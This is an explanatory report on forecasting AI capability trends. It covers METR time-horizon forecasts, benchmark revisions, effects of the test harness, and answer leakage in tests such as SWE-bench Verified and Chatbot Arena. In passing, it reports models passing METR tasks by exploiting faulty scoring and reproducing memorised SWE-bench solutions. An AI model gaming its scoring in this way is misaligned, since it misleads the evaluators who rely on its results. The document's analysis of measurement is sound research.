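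Opus 4.6 is the hardest result to reconcile with the old rate, even with its very wide interval. Under the random-walk assumptions above, though, a miss by a factor of 3.8 after a year is only about 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual. The 207-day doubling time was probably too slow for this period, and the forecast probably should have had much wider error bars.

Forecasts are much more accurate when they restart from the latest data point. Opus 4.5, which came 73 days before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting that forward gives 6.8 hours if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and 7.9 hours at METR's 131-day doubling time for models since 2023. Both are below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6, but within the uncertainty interval.

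These differences matter because METR uses the trend in safety assessments. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend. It then extrapolated six months ahead to estimate the most OpenAI's models might be able to do, and compared that estimate with its threat models. Six months of growth is a factor of 1.8 if the doubling time is 207 days, and 4.2 if it is 89 days, as METR later estimated for models since 2024.

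### Forecasts that people put on record

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. She wrote that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because growth might have become faster.

Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. She did not take METR's estimate literally. She argued that Opus 4.6 could already solve most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time, and that agents elsewhere had completed very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

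At the time of her January forecast, Opus 4.5 had a published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending that to 31 December at METR's three growth rates gives about 20 hours (trend since 2019), 40 hours (since 2023) and 112 hours (since 2024). Her January median was close to the lowest of these figures. One new model then led her, an experienced forecaster, to a March guess close to the highest.

It may be impossible to say which forecast was better. METR's January suite is unreliable above 16 hours, and adding longer tasks changes what is being measured. In an informal poll, about ten METR staff gave an average probability of around 60% that such a question would get a clear answer. Cotra adds that a month-long project, unlike an hour of debugging, can usually be split into smaller jobs for several people. If agents learn to divide work this way, horizons measured in one person's time could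 rise sharply even if the agents get little better at each piece.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares AI results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that changed some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
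|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. This is a good result for one-year forecasts, but most respondents combined trends with judgement, so it doesn't show how well trend lines alone would have done. Epoch AI thinks part of the error on Cybench came from people who ignored the existing trend. A rival forecast helps in judging the size of an error. On SWE-bench Verified, the median missed by 7 points, and a forecast of no progress after o3 would have missed by 9.

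The AI 2027 scenario contained a larger set of predictions, which its own writers graded. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 1 means exactly as fast as predicted. Overall progress came out at roughly 0.65. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published, because that curve contained an error.

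Either number is defensible, but readers in 2025 saw only the faster curve. The favorable grade also covers the easy part of the central trajectory. That trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour in February, so staying on pace would take nearly seven doublings in eleven months, or about one every seven weeks.

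The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are included. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Later in 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, after it had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Some of the apparent improvement may come from removing those predictions.

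Another approach is to predict a model's horizon from its scores on other tests before METR has measured it. In February 2026, an independent analyst made such predictions for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. The analyst added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's index method and estimated each model's capability from ten benchmarks. The analyst then related capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using eight models that METR had already tested. The method reproduced the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very closely, but both were among the eight models used to build it.

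For the new models, the method put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, mostly because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and adding that one model made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, look harder. This put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead, although neither it nor Opus 4.6 had taken a new test. The analyst also suspected that companies publish the scores that make their models look good. In the analyst's social media poll, followers expected 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6, the same figure that the 131-day extrapolation from Opus 4.5 gives.

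### What a preregistered forecast would contain

Most of these disputes arose because the forecasters had left something open that they or their critics could settle afterwards. Preregistration closes those gaps. The forecaster publishes the forecast and the rules for judging it, with a date stamp, before the results exist. For a capability trend, the document would need:

- The data cut-off, with a saved copy of every score in the fit. In the survey, the starting figure for AI companies' revenue used an OpenAI number from August 2024, four months old, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 came out at about half the true figure.
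- The suite version and the analysis code, since a change in either can move the horizons.
- The inclusion rule for later models. Claude Opus 4 scored 101 minutes in May 2025, close to the 80 that the 207-day rate predicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would improve the line's record, but a rule that admits only new records excludes it, because o3 had already reached 121.
- The equation, the target dates and a full interval for each date, covering new shocks and measurement error as well as the uncertain slope.
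- At least two rivals, such as no growth and the latest record extended at the long-run rate.
- A rule for failed measurements. If the suite can't measure the next model, the forecaster might accept a lower bound as the result, or name a replacement suite in advance.
- The scoring rule, including how to combine several forecasts into one grade.

A good scoring rule rewards narrow intervals but punishes misses. One standard choice is the interval score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $x$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

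$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance of } x \text{ outside the interval}),$$

and lower is better. With horizons measured in doublings, Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 wide. It runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so $\alpha$ is 0.4 and each doubling outside it costs 5 points. An outcome of 24 hours would score 1.4. An outcome of 100 hours, which is 1.3 doublings too high, would score 8. A vaguer forecaster who had offered 10 to 160 hours would score 4 in both cases, losing to Cotra in the first and beating her in the second.

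One score of this kind is weak evidence, because a single model that happened to do unusually well or badly can decide it. Forecasts for several dates add less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts if they share a starting point, as the three misses for the 207-day line do. Farmer and Lafond, whose forecasts also overlapped, simulated many copies of their whole dataset, ran the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors were larger than the simulated ones. METR's public data would allow the same test, with a new forecast at each past release date.

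## Benchmark versions and test conditions

A forecast can be checked against later results only if both come from the same test. A change of test in between can bend the trend line even if models improve at a steady rate. For example, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% when METR revised its suite in January 2026. Suppose horizons really double every 196 days, or 1.86 times a year, and a change of suite during the year lengthens them all by 55%. The change adds 0.63 of a doubling, so the chart shows 2.49 doublings for that year and a doubling time of 147 days.

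Testers can cause such a bend by changing the tasks, the harness or model settings, or the calculation that turns results into a score. The remedy depends on which of these changed.

### Changed tasks

METR calls its original suite Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1) and the January 2026 version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). For TH1.1, METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could easily pass by exploiting the scoring. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both.

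By subtraction, 102 tasks carried over unchanged. Another 13 differ only in their human time, which doesn't affect a model's run. Old runs of these 115 tasks, about half of the new suite, are therefore still usable.

The table shows how the revision changed the 50% horizons of seven models.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
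| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Scores fell for the weak models and rose for the strong ones, so the line became steeper. Calculated from only the first and last rows, the doubling time drops from 172 days to 151. In METR's fits to all the frontier models since 2023, it drops further, from 165 days to 131.

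METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. The repairs may have contributed too, since fixing a confusing task helps only models that were already capable of doing it. The choice of models may also explain some of the change, because the old suite had 17 record-setting models and the new one has 11.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak evidence that the two suites agree. The interval is wide enough to allow for an entirely new set of tasks. These suites share many tasks, so their results should agree more closely than results from two unrelated sets would.

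FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had a larger revision. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest.

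backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Stable rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a trend line also depends on the gaps between models' scores, and fixing problems changes those gaps unevenly. For example, if one problem in ten has a wrong reference answer, so that a correct solution earns nothing, and these problems are otherwise typical, fixing them adds more points to a stronger model's score than to a weaker one's.

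| True share solved | Score with the faulty answers | True odds of success | Odds calculated from the faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 81% | 9.0 | 4.3 |

Fixing the answers multiplies the weakest model's odds by 1.1 and the strongest model's by 2.1. Before the repair, an index based on odds would show progress levelling off as models approached 90%. If only new models were then scored on the repaired version, the index would jump. Epoch AI reduced this problem by running some notable earlier models on v2.

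Faulty tasks are common enough that any benchmark in a trend line may need a repair of this kind. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect model would score about 70% and the line would level off there. If the broken tasks accepted wrong solutions, weak models would gain up to 30 points they hadn't earned and the line would be too shallow from the start. To correct old scores, a reader needs to know which tasks are broken and whether each one rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones.

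### Changed harness or effort setting

In the same revision, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three models on both suites with both kinds of software, so the effect of the new software on the horizons can be separated from the effect of the new suite. Horizons are again in minutes.

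| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Switching the software from Vivaria to Inspect cut o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect, so the effect of each change depends on the other. Some of the difference is probably noise between runs. METR's conclusion that the software explains only a small part of the overall revision looks right, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks.

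Vivaria gave higher scores on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, but only three tasks differed significantly, so a small group of faulty tasks doesn't explain Vivaria's advantage. METR suspects that Vivaria's harness, including its prompts, suited those two models slightly better. A harness that suits older models makes progress look slower than it is, so replacing it makes the fitted line steeper.

The effect can be far larger on other tests. On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

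The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These determine what to keep, shorten or drop when a long run produces more material than a model can usefully keep in context. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. A chart that compared earlier models' Standard scores with Astra's 99.9% would make the effect of changing harness look like progress between models.

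The gap looks even bigger when these scores are converted to odds of success, which are about 1.7 at 62.7% and 999 at 99.9%, a ratio of nearly 600. The choice of harness could therefore greatly change an index that used log-odds without limiting the influence of near-perfect scores.

Some evaluations have good reason to change the harness between models. METR first tries each new model on a small development set, chooses a suitable harness, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It may use a simple loop such as ReAct or a company's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. This gives a better estimate of what someone could get out of the model, which is what a safety assessment needs. But some of the measured growth then comes from better harnesses. A fixed harness avoids this but may understate the ability of new models that work in ways its designers didn't anticipate. Running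 both, as ARC Prize did, shows how much of the result depends on the harness.

A model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, can also determine whether it outranks another model. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, when set to "max", but ties with its leading rivals at 62 when set one step lower, to "xhigh". A frontier line that uses the highest published scores therefore also reflects the effort settings testers were willing to pay for.

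### Changed estimates

A model's score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) can change even if nobody retests the model, because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together. Each new score can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated ability of every model tested on it. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its tables and at 142.7 in a later one. At 14 points a year, the difference is about ten days of progress.

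The anchors can have a larger effect. If $c_m$ is a model's ability on the raw scale, its published score is

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{c_m - c_S}{c_G - c_S},$$

where $c_S$ and $c_G$ are the raw abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Take raw abilities of 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 3 for a newer model, which gives the newer model a score of 160. If a new benchmark then lowers the estimate for GPT-5 to 1.9, the newer model's score rises to 161.6, although its own raw ability is still 3. All slopes on the chart become about 5% steeper, so 14 points a year turns into 14.7.

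A change of scale like this multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio. Epoch AI's finding that progress became about 90% faster in 2024 is therefore less sensitive to rescaling than the number of points per year. The ratio can still change if new data affect some models more than others. On Anthropic's internal index, the estimated speed-up was 1.7 in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model and 1.9 in METR's review. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. So the difference between the two figures doesn't show that progress accelerated between the two reports.

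Time horizons also depend on how they are calculated, and METR (2026) warns that they are becoming more sensitive to this as models outgrow the suite. March's regularisation correction is one example. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts when estimating human times raises horizons by 28% to 47%. At 131 days per doubling, that equals 47 to 73 days of progress, so making the change only for new models would create a visible step in the trend. Making it for every model would mostly raise the whole line.

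Changed estimates are the easiest problem to fix, because anyone with the saved results can recalculate all the points the same way. Changed tasks and harnesses usually require new runs.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Examination boards face the same difficulty when they replace questions, and they deal with it by linking the two versions. One method is to keep some questions in both. If the group taking the new version does as well as the earlier group on the shared questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are harder. Item response theory can then put all the questions on one difficulty scale. Linking AI tests this way requires shared tasks with identical wording, scoring and conditions.

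The other method is to give both versions to the same test-takers, which here means re-running old models on the new suite. If $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are a model's horizons on the two suites, a simple link is

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = A + B\log_2 h_{\text{old}}.$$

The constant $A$ moves the line up or down. $B$ changes the slope, so the doubling time on the new suite is the doubling time on the old suite divided by $B$.

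Fitting this equation to the seven models in METR's comparison gives $A=-1.53$ and $B=1.26$. The suites agree at a horizon of about an hour. The new suite tends to give longer horizons above that point and shorter ones below it. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, the same as METR's new fit. The exact match is partly luck, because seven noisy points can't determine $B$ that precisely and the two GPT-4 versions strongly influence the fit. Still, a relationship of this kind is enough to explain the apparent speed-up between the suites.

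A link is reliable only over the range of models used to estimate it. GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds on the old suite, which this equation would convert to about 0.3 seconds. The average doubling time from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 154 days, compared with 187 days if GPT-2's horizon stays at two seconds.

METR leaves the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 unchanged and joins them to the new estimates. This is the more plausible choice because the horizons of such weak models depend mostly on the very short tasks, whereas all 73 added tasks came from HCAST. The long-run doubling time on the joined series is still 196 days.

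But the join may exaggerate the bend in the line. From GPT-3.5 to the first GPT-4, the horizon grew ninefold on the original suite but less than sixfold on the joined series, because GPT-4's estimate fell and GPT-3.5's stayed the same. Growth on the joined series therefore looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. METR reports that a straight line fits the joined series slightly less well. Anyone searching that series for a structural break should repeat the search on the original suite, which has estimates for all the models from the first seven years, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

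Readers can do this because METR publishes both series, along with the data and a dated log of changes. If METR had overwritten the old values, the faster growth since 2023 would have looked like a new finding about AI progress.

### The November 2026 update

The tasks in METR's latest revision, TH2, extend the measurements beyond TH1.1's 16-hour limit. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This falls between the TH1.1 figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it isn't by itself evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down.

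A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year. If a poor join accounted for half a doubling a year, the true doubling time would be 4.2 months, and if it accounted for a whole one, 5.1 months.

Linking the old suite to one with much longer tasks is difficult because few models give useful results on both. A model with a ten-minute horizon will fail nearly every task that takes a person days, so its results are little help in comparing the difficulty of those tasks. A model that solves almost everything on the old suite has no precise horizon there. The best models for the link are the ones in between, and on TH1.1 the frontier went from about five hours to twelve in under three months. $B$, which determines the slope, is hard to estimate from models so close together with intervals as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's.

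The human times are a second possible source of error. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, which would make growth look slower than it is. Unlike most of the variations in that reanalysis, this bias could change the doubling time. The public data can't rule it out, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it.

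Kinniment and colleagues include a section on robustness checks and separate appendices on difficulty estimation and human baselines, on time-horizon diagnostics, and on a modelling method called MCI. Diagnostics are especially useful when a benchmark suite adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that test whether the time a task takes humans still tracks its difficulty for AI. If that relationship changes where the new tasks begin, a bend in the horizon line could reflect a change in how ability converts to hours.

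To separate these explanations, readers need three trend lines: one fitted to the old tasks alone up to the 16-hour limit, one to the new tasks alone, and one to both sets joined. The first two should have similar slopes over the models they share. If only the joined line speeds up, the most likely cause is joining the two sets.

### Models that can no longer be re-run

Linking through common models works only while those models are available. METR re-estimated fewer than half of its models in January, partly because some had been withdrawn and partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. Time is also an obstacle, since a METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

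It is best to link a model's scores across task suites before the model is withdrawn. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the two models. It used Vivaria, the old software, for both, so those two points combine new tasks with old software. This seems to matter little, since the three models tested on the new suite with both the old and new software scored almost the same under each.

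Testers can use saved runs to compare some withdrawn models with newer ones. For METR's suite, a withdrawn model's runs on the 115 tasks with unchanged definitions are still valid, and testers could use item response theory to place the model on the same scale as newer models. FrontierMath v2 changed both the problem statements and the evaluation procedures. Testers could regrade saved answers if only the reference answer was wrong, but a problem with a new statement would need a new attempt, which isn't possible with a withdrawn model.

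Models with public weights are a more permanent solution, because testers can keep a copy. METR has already measured several, including gpt-oss-120b and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Running a few of these on every new suite would give all the revisions some models in common. Testers would have to keep the exact weights and the software that runs them the same, since METR notes that it has to look for a provider whose service is stable and correct. Today's open models will also become too weak to link future suites of very long tasks, so testers would need to add newer models before the old ones stopped being useful.

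### A version record for each point

Companies have started to state which version of a benchmark they used. In OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2, eight of the nine benchmarks that thezvi lists have a version number, including Automation Bench 1.0.6. A version number identifies the tasks, but a plotted point also depends on the test conditions and the calculation. Each point should have a record like the one below, and if any entry changes, a new value should be added and the old one kept.

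| What to record | Why it matters, with an example |
|---|---|
| Suite version and the version of every task | TH1 and TH1.1 have only 102 identical tasks |
| Version of the human times | The January revision changed the times of 26 existing tasks |
| Harness and its version | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Effort setting | Fable 5.2 leads at "max" and ties at "xhigh" |
| Version of the analysis code | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about 14.5 hours before METR's March correction and 12 after it |
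| Edition of a jointly estimated index, with its models, benchmarks and anchors | o1's ECI score was 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another |
| Method of linking, and the models or tasks in common | GPT-2's horizon on the joined METR series is its unconverted TH1 value |
| Earlier values for the same model | Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1 and 320 on TH1.1 |

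## Held-out test sets and leaked answers

A complete version record tells a reader which test a model took, but not whether the model had already seen the answers. Once a benchmark's tasks are public, they can raise the scores of later models in several ways:

- **Direct contamination.** The tasks or their solutions end up in the training data, and the model remembers them.
- **Practice on similar tasks.** A company that knows what a test contains can commission thousands of tasks like it. The paper on HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, describes each task, which would be enough to start from. Practice of this kind teaches a real skill, but the score then overstates how well the model does on other work.
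- **Repeated selection.** A company tests many versions of a model on the same benchmark and releases the one with the best score, which is partly the luckiest one.

### Why exposure steepens the line

If exposure multiplies a model's time horizon by a factor $g$, then

$$\log_2 h_{\text{measured}} = \log_2 h_{\text{true}} + \log_2 g.$$

Suppose true horizons rise from 10 minutes to 160 in two years, which is four doublings of about 183 days each. If leakage doesn't affect the first model's measured horizon but doubles the last one's, the chart rises from 10 minutes to 320, which is five doublings of 146 days each. If leakage doubled both horizons, the slope would not change.

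The fitted line also depends on how leakage affects the models in between. With five evenly spaced models, a least-squares line shows all five doublings if leakage builds up steadily in $\log_2 g$, but only 4.8 doublings if just the last model benefits.

Newer models have usually had more exposure to a test. A model trained before the test came out can't have seen it, while each later model may have seen more copies, discussions and worked solutions. Developers of later models have also had longer to build practice material. Exposure doesn't always increase, though, because companies can get better at filtering their training data.

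A leak could double a model's horizon by letting it pass about ten tasks it would otherwise have failed. This follows from the rough calculation for METR's original suite of 170 tasks, where one doubling corresponds to about six points of raw score.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of leakage in a major benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The original repairs are all public, and many companies train on code from these projects.

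In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details missing from the task description.

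Flaws like these make leaked information more useful. To pass one task from Django, a web framework, a model must add a parameter with a specific name that the task description doesn't give. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that parameter and the approximate version of Django that introduced it. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point gain that prompted the audit. Leakage could therefore be large enough to matter when the top score rises by only a few points. This doesn't prove that leakage produced the gain, because some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

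OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original repair, and 15 turns in which to get three other models to reveal what they knew. A second model graded the answers, and another check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models showed strong contamination on some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change from a short piece of the task description.
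- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function, and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, recalled details of the description and the repair.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training, and has stopped reporting scores on it. The audit is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weaker evidence about the trend, because OpenAI didn't estimate how many points leakage added or run the same memory test on a series of older models. Also, a model that can recite a repair under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task normally.

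Kwa and colleagues found a 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified. Models' growing exposure to the benchmark could explain part of that speed, as could the errors they suspected in the human completion times, so the result is weak confirmation of fast growth. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Public tests and fresh equivalents

A cleaner way to measure leakage is to write a new test that matches the public one and give both to the same models. If $s$ is a score in log-odds, the gap for model $m$ is

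$$G_m = s_m^{\text{public}} - s_m^{\text{fresh}}.$$

If the gap between scores on the old and new tests is the same for every model, the new test may just be harder. A gap that grows with release date distorts the slope, so a study needs models released over several years to measure the distortion.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. The gap depended more on who had trained the model than on when. The frontier models of the time showed little sign of overfitting, so a trend line fitted only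 to frontier models would have been fairly safe on GSM8K.

For software, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on tasks from projects outside the benchmark. Part of this 23-point difference may come from general knowledge of how famous projects organise their files, which would also help with new bugs in those projects.

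Removing exact copies of a test from the training data only partly solves the problem. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models trained on different bodies of text. It measures overlap by how surprising a benchmark's words are, given how often each word occurs in the training text. This measure ignores word order, so it can't detect memorised answers, but models still scored better when the words were less surprising. A company can therefore raise a score by choosing training text that resembles the test, without copying any tasks.

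### Publishing the best of many versions

Selection can inflate scores even if no task leaks. Suppose a company has $n$ equally good versions of a model, and each version's score includes random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. If the company publishes only the best score, it gains on average:

| Versions tested | Average gain from luck, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
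| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |

The last row corresponds to a real case. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If a company had tested one version of an earlier model and 27 of a later one, its published score would have risen by about two standard deviations without any progress.

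The size of this effect depends on how much of the noise differs between versions. It would be small if all the versions got nearly the same votes or attempted the same tasks with the same luck. But a real company's versions aren't equally good, and picking the best also picks the one that best suits the voters' tastes.

Singh and colleagues also found that access to the Arena's data was unequal. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In the best case in their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's performance on similar prompts. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but private testing was an acknowledged feature of the site.

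Companies have less opportunity to do this with METR's chart. METR tests the models itself, and its policy is to publish every estimate it is confident in once the model is public. It adapts its harness on a development set that is separate from the larger test set it scores. If METR chose the harness on the scored tasks, it would be selecting for luck, just as a company does when it picks the best of 27 versions.

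### Who holds the tasks

Keeping tasks private prevents most of these problems, but "private" covers very different arrangements.

| Test | Who has access to the tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | ARC Prize, and the companies whose servers run the models | A company could record the tasks during a test |
| ARC Prize, private set | ARC Prize, which runs competition entries offline | It can't test a model that is available only on its owner's servers |
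| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems and solutions | One developer has material that its rivals lack |
| METR's suite | METR, and the companies that run the models during a test | Outsiders can't inspect most of the tasks |
| LiveCodeBench, a dated test of programming problems | Everyone, once the problems are published | Only problems newer than the model are a fair test |

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's original problems, but this became widely known only after the company had announced a high score on them. Epoch AI withholds the solutions to a holdout set. If OpenAI's scores drop more on that set than other companies' scores do, that would suggest that access to the other problems helped its models. A drop in OpenAI's scores alone would not be enough, because the holdout problems might be harder.

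METR requires the providers of open-weight models to keep no data from its private tasks, but this safeguard is only contractual, and METR can't see what happens on the providers' machines. ARC Prize protects its private set better by running it offline. However, offline testing requires the model's weights, which the owners of the strongest models usually won't share, so a frontier trend line based on such tests would usually leave those models out.

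Tests made of dated problems don't need to be kept secret, because a model whose training data end in June can't have trained on problems first published in July. The results can also expose leakage, since a model that has memorised old problems will do suddenly worse on those published after its training data end. But each new batch of problems is in effect a new version of the test, so a long trend line needs the same links between versions as it would for any other revised benchmark.

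### Secrecy and inspection

Keeping a test secret protects it from leaks, but it also stops outsiders from finding its mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the descriptions, tests and original fixes. An equally faulty private test might go uncorrected for years. Several compromises are possible, each protecting against a different problem.

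Publishing sample tasks is the easiest way to let readers judge a private test set. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique in Gary Marcus's newsletter, describes one of METR's published tasks, which is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes. From examples like this, the critique concludes that METR's tasks are diverse and of high quality, but it rejects the way METR turns them into a chart. Samples can therefore settle disputes about the quality of the tasks, but not about how the results are charted. They are informative about the private tasks only if METR chose them to be typical, and every task it publishes becomes less useful for testing later models.

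A trusted custodian could let reviewers read all the tasks in confidence, which would catch faulty tasks that samples miss. The custodian should not depend on a developer for money or give one developer special access. The arrangement for FrontierMath drew criticism on both grounds.

METR could protect against unannounced changes to its tasks by publishing a hash of each one before testing a model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the run records identified each task by its hash, anyone could recompute the hash once METR released the task and confirm that it was the one the model had attempted. For very short tasks, METR would need to add a secret random string to each file before hashing it, or someone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash. Hashes would not show whether the tasks are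 any good.

Releasing everything after a suite retires, including the transcripts, allows the fullest check. By then, however, the disputed scores may already have influenced forecasts and policy. Testers also have a reason to keep postponing the release. METR links its suites through shared tasks, and a task can't be used to link suites once its answer is public. A reasonable rule would be to set the release date in advance, withhold a small set of linking tasks, and publish their hashes.

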